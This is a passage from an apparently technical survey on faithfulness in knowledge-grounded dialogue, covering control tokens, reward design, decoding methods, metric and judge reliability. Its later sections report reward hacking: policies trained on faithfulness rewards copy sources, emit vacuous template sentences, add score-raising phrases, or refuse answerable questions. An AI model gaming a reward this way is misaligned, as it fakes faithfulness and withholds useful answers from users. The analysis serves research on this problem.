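The drawback of the control tokens looks larger in the examples. A user who has just heard about unicycles replies that they have no sense of balance and find even a bike hard. GPT-2 without the tokens responds with slightly clumsy sympathy and a question. With them, it responds that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials". In another conversation, a user asks when a chemist created a Chanel perfume. The uncontrolled T5 answers that it was in the 1920s, while the controlled one repeats the whole source sentence about flappers and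 the liberated spirit of the decade.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues found a much larger loss when they had people rate T5 with and without the tokens. Three raters judged 200 replies from each model and scored the faithful ones from 1 to 4 on other qualities. "Cooperative" means a reply fits the previous turn and tries to help, and "abstractive" means it reuses the knowledge in a new way.

| Model | Training data | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Engaging | Abstractive |
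|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| T5 with control tokens | Wizard of Wikipedia | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| T5 with control tokens | FaithDial | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| T5 with contrastive training | FaithDial | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 | 2.92 |

(One average, 0.92, is below the bottom of the scale, so at least that figure must be wrong.)

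The tokens lowered cooperativeness by about a point on both datasets. On Wizard of Wikipedia, they also removed a good deal of hallucination. On FaithDial, hallucination fell by only 2.4 points, well within sampling error for 200 replies, so the tokens made replies less helpful with little or no reduction in hallucination. The two studies may have reached different results because they asked different questions. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues asked whether the reply followed naturally from the previous turn, and a reply that states a relevant fact can do that without helping the user.

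The model in the last row of the table, which used contrastive training, scored best on every quality, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Contrastive training teaches a model to match a conversation with its faithful reply and to separate it from up to eight unfaithful ones. To make these, the researchers changed a verb or a name in the knowledge sentence and had a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia respond to the altered version. They also used hallucinated replies from the original dataset.

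Filtering the training data is a simple alternative to control tokens. When Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues discarded the labels and trained T5 only on the roughly 12,000 human replies that passed all three tests, a classifier judged 91.9% of its replies entailed, compared with 89.0% for the model with tokens. The remaining advantage of tokens is that a designer can change the style later, so the same model could be strictly factual about medicines and chattier about music.

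### A reward with four parts

Instead of suppressing chat, a reward can include separate scores for conversational qualities. Baheti and colleagues add up four scores, each between 0 and 1, with equal weights:

- Faithfulness: the FaithDial critic's estimate that the knowledge text supports the reply.
- Fluency: a classifier's estimate that the reply is good English.
- Engagement: a model's estimate of how likely the reply is to get a response.
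- Diversity: the average TF-IDF of the reply's words, which is higher for words that are rare in the training data, with a deduction for very short replies.

Their training method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), is offline, meaning that it learns from existing human replies and doesn't need new samples from the policy. It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate the data. A small value network learns to predict the reward that this model's own replies would earn for each prompt, and the advantage of a human reply is the sum of its four scores minus that prediction. Suppose the prediction is 2.5. An anecdote about surfing that earns 2.1 has an advantage of −0.4, so A-LoL discards it. A supported reply that earns 2.8 has an advantage of 0.3 and stays in. Training then imitates the remaining replies, with a weight for each of

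advantage × (probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model).

The method limits this ratio because training becomes unstable if the ratio swings too far. It also samples high-advantage replies more often. In ordinary imitation, every reply, including the anecdote, would have a weight of 1.

The researchers trained DialoGPT, a model with 355 million parameters, on Wizard of Wikipedia and tested it on FaithDial. A-LoL discarded 39% of the training replies. The table includes a variant that calculates the probability ratio separately for each token. Density measures copying, so lower is better.

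| Replies | Faithfulness | Fluency | Engagement | Diversity | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 5.43 |
| More imitation | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 5.88 |
| A-LoL | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 5.39 |
| A-LoL, ratio per token | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 3.39 |
| Human replies in FaithDial | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Faithfulness accounts for three quarters of the variant's gain in total reward. The other scores hardly changed, perhaps because the starting model already did about as well on them as people do. So the experiment shows that a model can become more faithful without becoming less engaging by this measure, but it doesn't show that the engagement score improved the model's conversation.

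The reduction in copying is more interesting, because nothing in the reward directly penalizes copying. The large reduction appears only in the per-token variant of A-LoL, although Baheti and colleagues credit A-LoL models in general. The standard version copied about as much as the starting model, and two of the simpler reward-based methods in the comparison copied less.

Better data improved results more than the better algorithm did. A model trained only to imitate FaithDial's edited replies scored 0.99 on faithfulness and 2.31 on Density, and its total reward matched the best A-LoL result from Wizard of Wikipedia. Adding per-token A-LoL to that model lowered Density to 1.82 and raised engagement from 0.75 to 0.78.

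The scores also rank most of the trained models above the people who wrote FaithDial, mainly because the fluency classifier gives the human replies only 0.81. This ranking is hard to believe, and the researchers had no human raters for this task to check it.

Including engagement in a summed reward doesn't guarantee engaging replies either. In a separate test on Reddit comments, the researchers used PPO with five scores, including fluency, safety and engagement. Fluency rose from 0.92 to 0.97 and safety from 0.84 to 0.96, while engagement fell from 0.47 to 0.34. The total reward increased, but the policy answered many kinds of comments with lines like "I don't know what this means."

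### Mixing two predictions for each word

In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin leave the model's training alone and change how it picks each token. Their method, collaborative decoding (CoDe), runs the model twice at every step, once with the knowledge text and once with only the conversation. The run without the text tends to produce natural conversation, while the run with it supplies the facts. CoDe combines the two predictions as

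log p = α × log p(with text) + (1 − α) × log p(without text) + constant.

The weight α changes from token to token:

α = δCₖ / (C_c + δCₖ).

Here Cₖ is the model's confidence with the text and C_c is its confidence without it. Confidence is high when one token has most of the probability and the rest is spread over few tokens. The factor δ equals 3 when the two predictions agree and grows as they diverge, so a conflict between memory and text shifts the weight toward the text. If the two predictions are identical, α is 3/4. The prediction without the text gets more than half the weight only if it is more than three times as confident.

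This isn't always enough to keep a fact correct. In one of the paper's examples, the text states that Michael Jordan played 15 seasons, but the model has learned 14. Suppose the model gives "15" a probability of 0.6 with the text and 0.2 without it, and gives "14" the remaining probability in each case. By hand calculation, α is about 0.72, and "14" is still more likely, by roughly 52% to 48%.

CoDe therefore reranks the four most likely tokens. The combined probability makes up 40% of the new score, and the token's connection with the knowledge text makes up the other 60%. This connection is the average of two measures: how similar the token's internal representation is to one in the text, and how strongly the model attends to the text when producing the token. To outrank "14" in the Jordan example, "15" would need to score only about 0.06 higher on the two measures added together.

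An older method, context-aware decoding (CAD), does the opposite by amplifying whatever difference the text makes. In the formula above, this amounts to setting α to 2 and subtracting the prediction without the text. "15" would then be the most likely answer, at 90%. But CAD also suppresses anything the model would have said without the text, such as a friendly opening, which may be why its replies so often copy the text.

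On FaithDial with Llama 2, a separate judge model found 86.9% of replies faithful under greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token), 90.4% under CAD and 90.8% under CoDe. CoDe also had the highest diversity score, at 35.6, compared with 31.4 for greedy decoding and 29.2 for CAD. On a measure of using the text without copying long runs, CoDe did no better than greedy decoding, at about 30, and CAD scored 21.7. Removing CoDe's reranking step raised its score on that measure to 33.9 but lowered the share of faithful replies to 85.5%, so some trade-off remains between faithfulness and avoiding copying.

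Five annotators also compared CoDe's replies with those of other methods on 200 FaithDial examples. For naturalness, they preferred CoDe 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more likely tokens. They also found CoDe significantly more faithful than every method it was compared with. The paper calls the third criterion "creativity" in one place and "engagingness" in another. Annotators had to choose the reply that delivered knowledge interestingly and encouraged them to keep interacting, which is closer to engagement. CoDe's advantage on this criterion was mostly over CAD, which is unusually prone to copying. Annotators preferred CoDe 5.5 times as often as CAD but only 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding.

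### Should a system add anything of its own?

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues take the strict view that their system must not share unsupported or subjective information, such as "I love dogs, too!" They argue that the system's job is to inform, so users should be able to verify what it tells them. There are other arguments for this view. A language model has no dogs, so the example is false as well as unsupported. And when a reply mixes sourced facts with chat, a user may not know which parts to trust.

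On the permissive view, a system may add greetings, sympathy and questions as long as its factual claims have support. FaithDial's instructions to editors come close to this. They require information to come from the text, but encourage follow-up questions and invitations to share an opinion, and ask for sympathy when a user mentions something very unfortunate. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), a paper on voice assistants, prompts a model that grades faithfulness to ignore unsupported connecting phrases unless they assert or imply an unsupported fact. "Let me look that up" is acceptable if the answer follows, but counts as misleading if no answer comes.

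The main argument for the permissive view is that these additions make no claim about the subject, so they can't misinform anyone about it. Penalizing them teaches the policy to reply with only facts, even when a user has just said that they can't balance on a bike. Users also treat the system as a person, whether or not it acts like one. In a sample of FaithDial replies that admit ignorance, half were responses to personal questions or requests for opinions. If a user asks whether the system surfs, the answer isn't in the knowledge text, so a system confined to that text can only dodge the question.

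Both views rule out the dog, but they differ on a line like "I'm just your virtual bot!", which is true and useful but fails the strict view's word list because of the pronoun. A designer could fix this by stating in the knowledge text that the speaker is a computer program. Yang, Si and Lin use the same prompt for every method in their experiments, and it is looser than either view. Its sample replies, taken from FaithDial, include "I love taking showers!" and "I like jazz too", so the prompt encourages the invented tastes that FaithDial's editors were supposed to remove.

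The permissive rule is harder to apply because a friendly remark can contain a factual claim. For example, one user tells the system that they volunteer at a nursing home. According to the knowledge text, nursing homes offer short stays to people recovering from surgery, illness or injury, who may need physical, occupational or speech therapy. CoDe's reply congratulates the user and adds that they can assist people who need such therapy. This addition sounds encouraging, but it is also a claim about what volunteers may do, which the text doesn't mention.

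Questions can also mislead by what they imply. "Which of the two online forms did you use?" implies that there are two. *RAC* (2026) addresses this problem in conversational search, where a system asks the user to clarify a request. It trains a model to prefer clarifying questions that the retrieved passages support over ones they don't. It creates the unsupported examples by mixing tokens from a model that isn't tied to the passages into the output of one that is. CoDe mixes similar predictions to improve replies, so whether mixing helps evidently depends on how much the ungrounded model contributes and whether a later step checks the facts.

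A reward based on the permissive view would have to separate claims from everything else and check only the claims. By itself, that would give "That's nice!" a perfect score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids this with a grading prompt that scores naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness separately. A reply loses points for groundedness if it ignores relevant facts or makes up facts, and generic replies also lose points for engagingness.

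The best evidence for the permissive view is the comparison of T5 models trained on the two datasets. FaithDial's editors removed invented claims but kept the questions and expressions of sympathy, and the model trained on their replies hallucinated less than half as often as the one trained on the originals. Raters also found its faithful replies more cooperative and engaging. No one has trained T5 on a version of FaithDial containing only facts, which would show how much, if at all, the friendly additions reduce faithfulness.

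## How well do the metrics match human judgement?

Researchers test a faithfulness metric by comparing its scores with the judgements of people who have read both the reply and the knowledge text. When the two disagree, the metric may be ranking unsupported replies above supported ones. It may also rank replies well but give probabilities that are too high or too low, or use a cutoff that works for one kind of conversation but not another. These faults harm training in different ways, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which of them a metric has.

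### Ranking, calibration and cutoffs

Suppose a checker gives three supported replies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsupported replies 0.7 and 0.2. The supported reply scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported reply. That fraction, 0.67, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. Weak ranking is the hardest fault to repair, because adjusting the scores can't improve it unless their order changes.

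A checker can rank claims usefully and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 claims and 0.5 to each of another 100, and people find that the text supports 70 claims in the first group and 30 in the second. The checker is overconfident by 0.2 in both groups, so its expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of claims, is 0.2. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.3 would fix the probabilities. Without that correction, the error compounds across the claims in a reply. A designer who trusted the 0.9 would expect a reply with four such claims to be fully supported 66% of the time, but the real figure would be 24% if the claims are independent.

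*HalluScan* compared six hallucination detectors and found that good calibration and high AUROC often did not go together. The best-calibrated detector had a calibration error of 0.083 but only the fourth-best AUROC. The detector with the second-best AUROC had a calibration error of 0.372.

A metric cutoff can fail on new data. With token F1, for example, a 20-word reply that takes all its words from the knowledge text scores 0.85 when the text has 27 words and 0.14 when it has 271. An unsupported reply of the same length that shares 8 words with the text scores 0.34 with the short text and 0.05 with the long one. A cutoff of 0.5 separates the two replies with the short text but rejects both with the long one, although the supported reply scores higher each time.

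Probabilities from a trained model can have the same problem. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, on detecting misbehavior by AI systems rather than checking faithfulness. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 across all the benchmarks together, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168. It ranked examples well (the median AUROC was 0.905), but its average probability didn't match how common the misbehavior was in each benchmark. Choosing a new cutoff from ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, but it slightly lowered F1 on the benchmarks with validated labels, so ten labels aren't always enough.

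How much each fault matters depends on how the reward uses the score. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so a score that is 0.2 too high for every reply does no harm. Ranking those replies correctly matters a great deal, and AUROC can overstate how well a metric does this, because the metric may score well by telling easy prompts from hard ones. Calibration and cutoffs matter more when the reward depends on a pass mark, such as the 0.7 in *MedAgent-R1*'s gate or the ½ in the sentence checker that Pham and colleagues use.

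### Tests on dialogue replies

For dialogue, much of the evidence comes from BEGIN, a collection of labelled replies also used to test the FaithDial critic. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) used four systems to generate 12,288 replies for Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU_DoG and TopicalChat, whose conversations draw on Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles. The smaller count given earlier matches the size of BEGIN's test set. Three annotators judged each reply. By majority vote, 70.1% contained something unsupported, 6.4% were generic and the rest were fully supported. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

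The researchers then compared each reply with its knowledge text using BLEU, ROUGE-L, token F1, BERTScore, two other learned similarity metrics and Q². The median supported reply scored above the median unsupported one on every metric, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. On the similarity metrics, generic replies typically scored lower than unsupported ones. Using such a metric as a reward would therefore train a policy to invent something rather than say "I don't know about that".

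Copied wording strongly affected the scores. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues sorted the replies by Density, the copying measure described in earlier sections. On all of these metrics, unsupported replies that copied a lot scored higher on average than supported paraphrases, much as the accounting copy with "not" inserted scored higher than the human answer on token F1. Among the replies that copied least, only Q² still clearly separated the supported from the unsupported.

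Entailment classifiers had the same bias. They were much better at recognizing supported replies when the replies copied the source than when they paraphrased it, and they often labeled unsupported replies as supported if they copied a lot of its wording. None had an average F1 above 46% across the three classes.

The metrics also did worse on datasets with longer knowledge texts. These texts average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU_DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. On CMU_DoG and TopicalChat, supported replies scored nearly the same as unsupported ones. This doesn't prove that length is the cause, because the three datasets also differ in topic and conversational style. But some drop in token F1 is unavoidable with longer texts, as the 20-word reply shows.

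Nandwani and colleagues found an even larger drop for the FaithDial critic. These are F1 scores for identifying supported replies in BEGIN:

| Metric | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU_DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| FaithDial critic | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Q² | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| PMI-Faith | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The critic was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and is the best of the four metrics there, but it is almost useless on TopicalChat. The published figures don't show whether its cutoff is wrong for the other datasets or it ranks their replies badly. Its AUROC over all three datasets is 0.71, which by hand calculation is also the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported replies. The two would match if the test used only the critic's yes-or-no labels, which don't rank replies any more finely.

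### A phrase that raises the score

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied summaries, not dialogue, and asked whether metrics rely on superficial clues. They tested six:

- QuestEval, which generates and answers questions, much like Q²
- SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment model
- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained for evaluation
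- ChatGPT-DA, a prompt that has a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) rate the summary directly.

They first trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from shallow features, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the length of the summary relative to the source. A summary counted as easy if the network was confidently right about it and as hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and worst on the hard ones, with especially sharp drops for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. This suggests the metrics partly rely on these shallow features. But summaries with mistaken human labels would also tend to fall in the hard group, so some of the drop may come from labelling errors.

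The next test compared real corrections with edits that shouldn't affect the score. QuestEval's scores hardly improved when a person corrected the errors in a summary. Of the other five metrics, all but ChatGPT-DA gave a clearly higher score when the researchers left the errors in and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. The added sentence often raised the score as much as correcting the errors did. MiniCheck and UniEval also tended to give lower scores when a rewrite used a negation without changing the meaning.

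Finally, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries, and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Neither tells the reader anything about the subject. Yet when either one replaced the entire summary, the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by more than 0.2 on average. Appending one to the summary raised them by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. The researchers' examples, which they describe as cherry-picked, show much bigger jumps:

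| Metric | Original claim | Phrase alone | Claim plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

In the MiniCheck example, adding the incomplete sentence "The document discusses" after the claim that water has "structural memory" raises the score almost to the usual cutoff of 0.5. MiniCheck was designed to check one sentence at a time, and the phrase would raise the score less if a program scored it separately and didn't average the results.

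The phrases barely affected ChatGPT-DA's scores, but it had a different weakness. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, along with faithful summaries that repeated the falsehoods and unsupported summaries that stated the truth. ChatGPT-DA rarely scored the unsupported summary higher, but it did so more often when the faithful summary was false (3.1% of cases) than when the articles were accurate (0.2%).

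A metric can also miss a real improvement. Mei and colleagues trained a model to summarize conversations, and its ROUGE and BERTScore results only matched those of strong baselines. When they analyzed one dataset more closely, they found clear gains in faithfulness.

### Checkers and judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer checkers are better than most of the metrics in these studies, but they still make many mistakes. The main public comparison is LLM-AggreFact, with 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets that mostly cover summaries, answers to questions and reasoning steps. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

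In November 2026, the best published average balanced accuracy was 79.5%, from the decision model nimble-v4-max. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the same average for their company's system, which combines answers from three models. They ran the test themselves, though they froze the system beforehand and released its verdict on every claim. The system's balanced accuracy ranges from 60% on one dataset to 91% on another, so the average is a poor guide to its accuracy in a new domain. On the hardest dataset, all seven systems in their comparison score between 59% and 61%, which may partly reflect unreliable labels.

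The kind of error a metric makes matters as much as its average accuracy. Used alone, each of the two decision models inside GauntletScore accepts about 89% of supported claims but catches only about 67% of unsupported ones, so as a reward it would let about a third of unsupported claims through.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, show that two judges with the same score can make very different errors. They tested judges on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries based on supplied texts. Perplexity's decision model and gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model, both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. But Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At the study's prices, scoring the 80,000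 replies of the training run described earlier would cost less than $3 with Perplexity's model and about $330 with gpt-6-sol.

Several studies from 2026 compare language-model judges directly with people. The studies often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), the study closest to dialogue, evaluates a chat assistant that answers students' questions about policies from retrieved text. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the assistant's replies from 0 to 2. For groundedness, their average scores were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63, but their agreement on individual replies, measured by kappa, was only 0.40. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than the raters, and kappa was 0.14. Matching averages are enough to estimate a system's overall performance, but a reward has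 to score individual replies accurately because training depends on the differences between them.

Agreement is higher on some other tasks. *DocScope* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 matched the human labels 90.8% of the time (kappa 0.77) when judging the factual consistency of answers about long documents. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 and one person label answers about the geography of three cities. They agreed 91.6% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable (kappa 0.74).

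Agreement also depends on who labels the claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The annotators labelled different samples, which may account for some of the gap. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the paper attributes to a stricter standard for overstatement. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so no judge could have agreed with both of them on every claim.

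### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding includes a safeguard against errors that a judge tends to miss. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. Greetings and questions don't need support, which is close to the permissive view of conversation.

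Before checking whether the source supports a response, the benchmark disqualifies responses that don't answer the request. For example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model responds, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this sentence, but it tells the user almost nothing. Without this first step, a model could get a high score by being vague. The first version of the benchmark disqualified a response only if all three judges found it inadequate. Disqualification lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5% and moved the top model to second place.

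The benchmark uses several judges because language models tend to favor their own responses. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own output 3.23% higher on average than other models' output. That is enough to change the ranking, since the top two models were only 0.7 points apart.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version with the same requests but two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They chose these by comparing several models and prompts with human ratings of 320 responses, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to finding supported and unsupported responses. Both new judges scored about 65, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the original judges, scored 57.

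These judges are still weak at catching unsupported responses. The published rates imply that 252 of the 320 responses were supported and 68 were not. By hand calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the 68 unsupported responses. GPT-5 accepted only 22, but it also rejected 69 supported ones. Plain accuracy is useless for choosing a judge when most responses are good. A rule that accepted every response would catch no unsupported ones, yet it would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5.

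### Why a good test score doesn't make a good reward

In a test, the checker scores a fixed set of replies, but in training its scores influence which replies the policy writes next. If the policy samples eight replies to a prompt, the highest-scoring one may be the best, but it is also more likely than the others to be overrated. Training then makes similar replies more common. Over thousands of updates, the policy can learn to produce whatever features lead the checker to overrate a reply, even if such replies were rare in the test data.

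Training that optimizes against a checker can make it unreliable even when the domain stays the same. This is different from a cutoff that fails on a new domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses a fixed set of responses to study how a judge's calibration transfers between domains, and describes miscalibration there as a failure that arises without any optimization against the judge.

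A calculation with the error rates of Perplexity's model shows how this could happen. Before training, 35% of the policy's replies are unsupported, about the same as in the test data. In the second column of figures, training has made every kind of reply that the checker rejects ten times rarer relative to the kinds it accepts. In the last column, the unsupported replies that the checker misses are also three times as common relative to the supported replies it accepts. An accuracy reward could cause this increase if it favored those unsupported replies, for instance because the reference answers contain the same unsupported facts.

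| | Before training | Rejected replies rarer | Missed errors also more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies the checker accepts | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| Replies that are unsupported | 35% | 18% | 36% |
| Unsupported replies the checker catches | 69% | 18% | 7% |
| Checker's accuracy | 87% | 85% | 66% |

In the middle column, training has halved the share of unsupported replies, but the checker's acceptance rate overstates the improvement. The checker's overall accuracy has barely changed, even though it now catches only 18% of the remaining unsupported replies. In the last column, the policy is no more faithful than at the start, yet its score is near-perfect. The same concern applies to Du and Ji's reward model, which is 96% accurate.

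As the policy improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the checker's rejections, even if its error rates stay the same. At gpt-6-sol's error rates, when 35% of all replies are unsupported, 36% of the replies it rejects are actually supported. If training reduces the unsupported share to 5%, 85% of the rejected replies are actually supported. If the checker also tends to reject paraphrases, as the classifiers tested on BEGIN did, the resulting penalties push the policy toward copying. Copying can raise a faithfulness score even when the checker makes no mistakes.

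## How do models game a faithfulness reward, and what stops them?

A sentence copied word for word from a source is nearly always faithful to it. If the reward is the share of supported sentences, a policy can raise it by copying more, without getting better at writing faithful sentences of its own. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) warned that a reward based only on entailment could lead to summaries that mostly copy the document or contain little information. Pham and colleagues have since measured the extent of this copying when models write long answers to single questions from retrieved passages, but they didn't test dialogue.

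### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues treat a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are copied, and as authored otherwise.

Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, s_a the share of authored sentences that it accepts, and ρ the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. The reward is then

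R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

As long as the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the reward rises with ρ. Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that often need several short answers. On ELI5, which consists of requests for simple explanations from a Reddit forum, it rejected 23.9% and 3.0%. By hand calculation, those rates give these rewards:

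| Share of sentences copied | Reward on ASQA | Reward on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| half | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| all | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The model's own sentences are equally reliable in every row.

A better checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy. In RAGTruth, where people marked the errors in models' responses, 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves contained an error, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. A perfect checker would therefore still score a fully copied answer about 0.10 higher on average than one the model wrote entirely itself. The error rate fell steadily as the amount of copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

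The incentive to copy exists before any training. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward, those answers copied more than average for every model and dataset they tried.

### What the trained models did

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, with one, and with a deduction for copying. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely. These are the results on ASQA:

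| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
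| DPO, pairs that copy equally | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it even when given only the question, such as "The song was released." in reply to a question about a song. The table shows what share of the supported authored sentences are vacuous.

Plain GRPO raised the reward to 98.9, close to its maximum, but made the answers much less useful. After training, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole increase, because the checker accepted only about 96% of copied sentences before training. The policy must also have learned to choose safer sentences, and it used far fewer sentences overall.

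Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, copied less than 5% of its words. Instead, it learned a template whose most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match score was 0.5. These sentences work much like the neutral phrases that raised the scores of summaries, except that the policy learned these on its own.

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the remaining answers became shorter and less informative. In one example, a user asks about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The passage states that California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery, but Qwen3.5-4B trained with a KL penalty replies that the passages do not contain the answer. The checker often fails to reject such refusals, so refusing is an easy way to score well. Refusing probably also adds little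 to the KL penalty, because the starting model already refuses some questions.

A stronger penalty wouldn't solve this. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. With β at 0.04, the value used here, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's becomes about 12 times as likely relative to it. Raising β to 0.4 reduces that factor to about 1.3. Since the formula doesn't distinguish rewards earned by copying from rewards earned by better writing, a larger β weakens both kinds of learning together.

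The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of copied words. The researchers set the multiple at 0.071, the average advantage of copied sentences over authored ones on the training questions, to remove the incentive to copy. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions. Across all four models they trained, 47% of the refusals after this training were on questions that the passages at least partly answered, compared with about 15% for the untrained models.

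DPO increased copying less than plain GRPO did. Copying still rose when the researchers used only pairs whose two answers copied about equally, so favoring the better-supported answer is enough to make a model copy more from the passages.

### Would an accuracy reward have helped?

None of these rewards compared the answer with a reference. Exact match does, and it fell by 18 points under plain GRPO. Suppose the reward had been a weighted average of faithfulness and exact match, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of w on faithfulness. By hand calculation, the untrained model's average scores (0.871 for faithfulness and 0.455 for exact match) would give a higher reward than the GRPO model's (0.989 and 0.276) if w were below about 0.60. Above that weight, the GRPO model's 14-word answers would still score higher. The GRPO averages come from a policy trained on faithfulness alone, and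 training on the blend would produce a different policy. But the calculation shows that adding accuracy prevents this kind of gaming only if accuracy gets enough weight.

A harmonic mean penalizes a low score on one component more than a sum does. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses one for the opposite problem, in which a response can earn a high reward by covering most of a checklist while still containing a lot of low-quality material. The paper's method, FORK, splits the response into units and defines precision as the share that are both necessary and factually correct. Recall is the weighted share of the checklist that the response covers, and the reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. If exact match stands in for recall and the faithfulness reward for precision, an equally weighted harmonic mean is about 0.60 for the untrained Qwen model and 0.43 for the GRPO model.

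Calibration from demonstrations, which aims for the score of a human answer, would do little to stop copying. If the reward is the share of supported sentences, a fully supported human answer and text copied from the source both score 1.

### Authored-sentence credit

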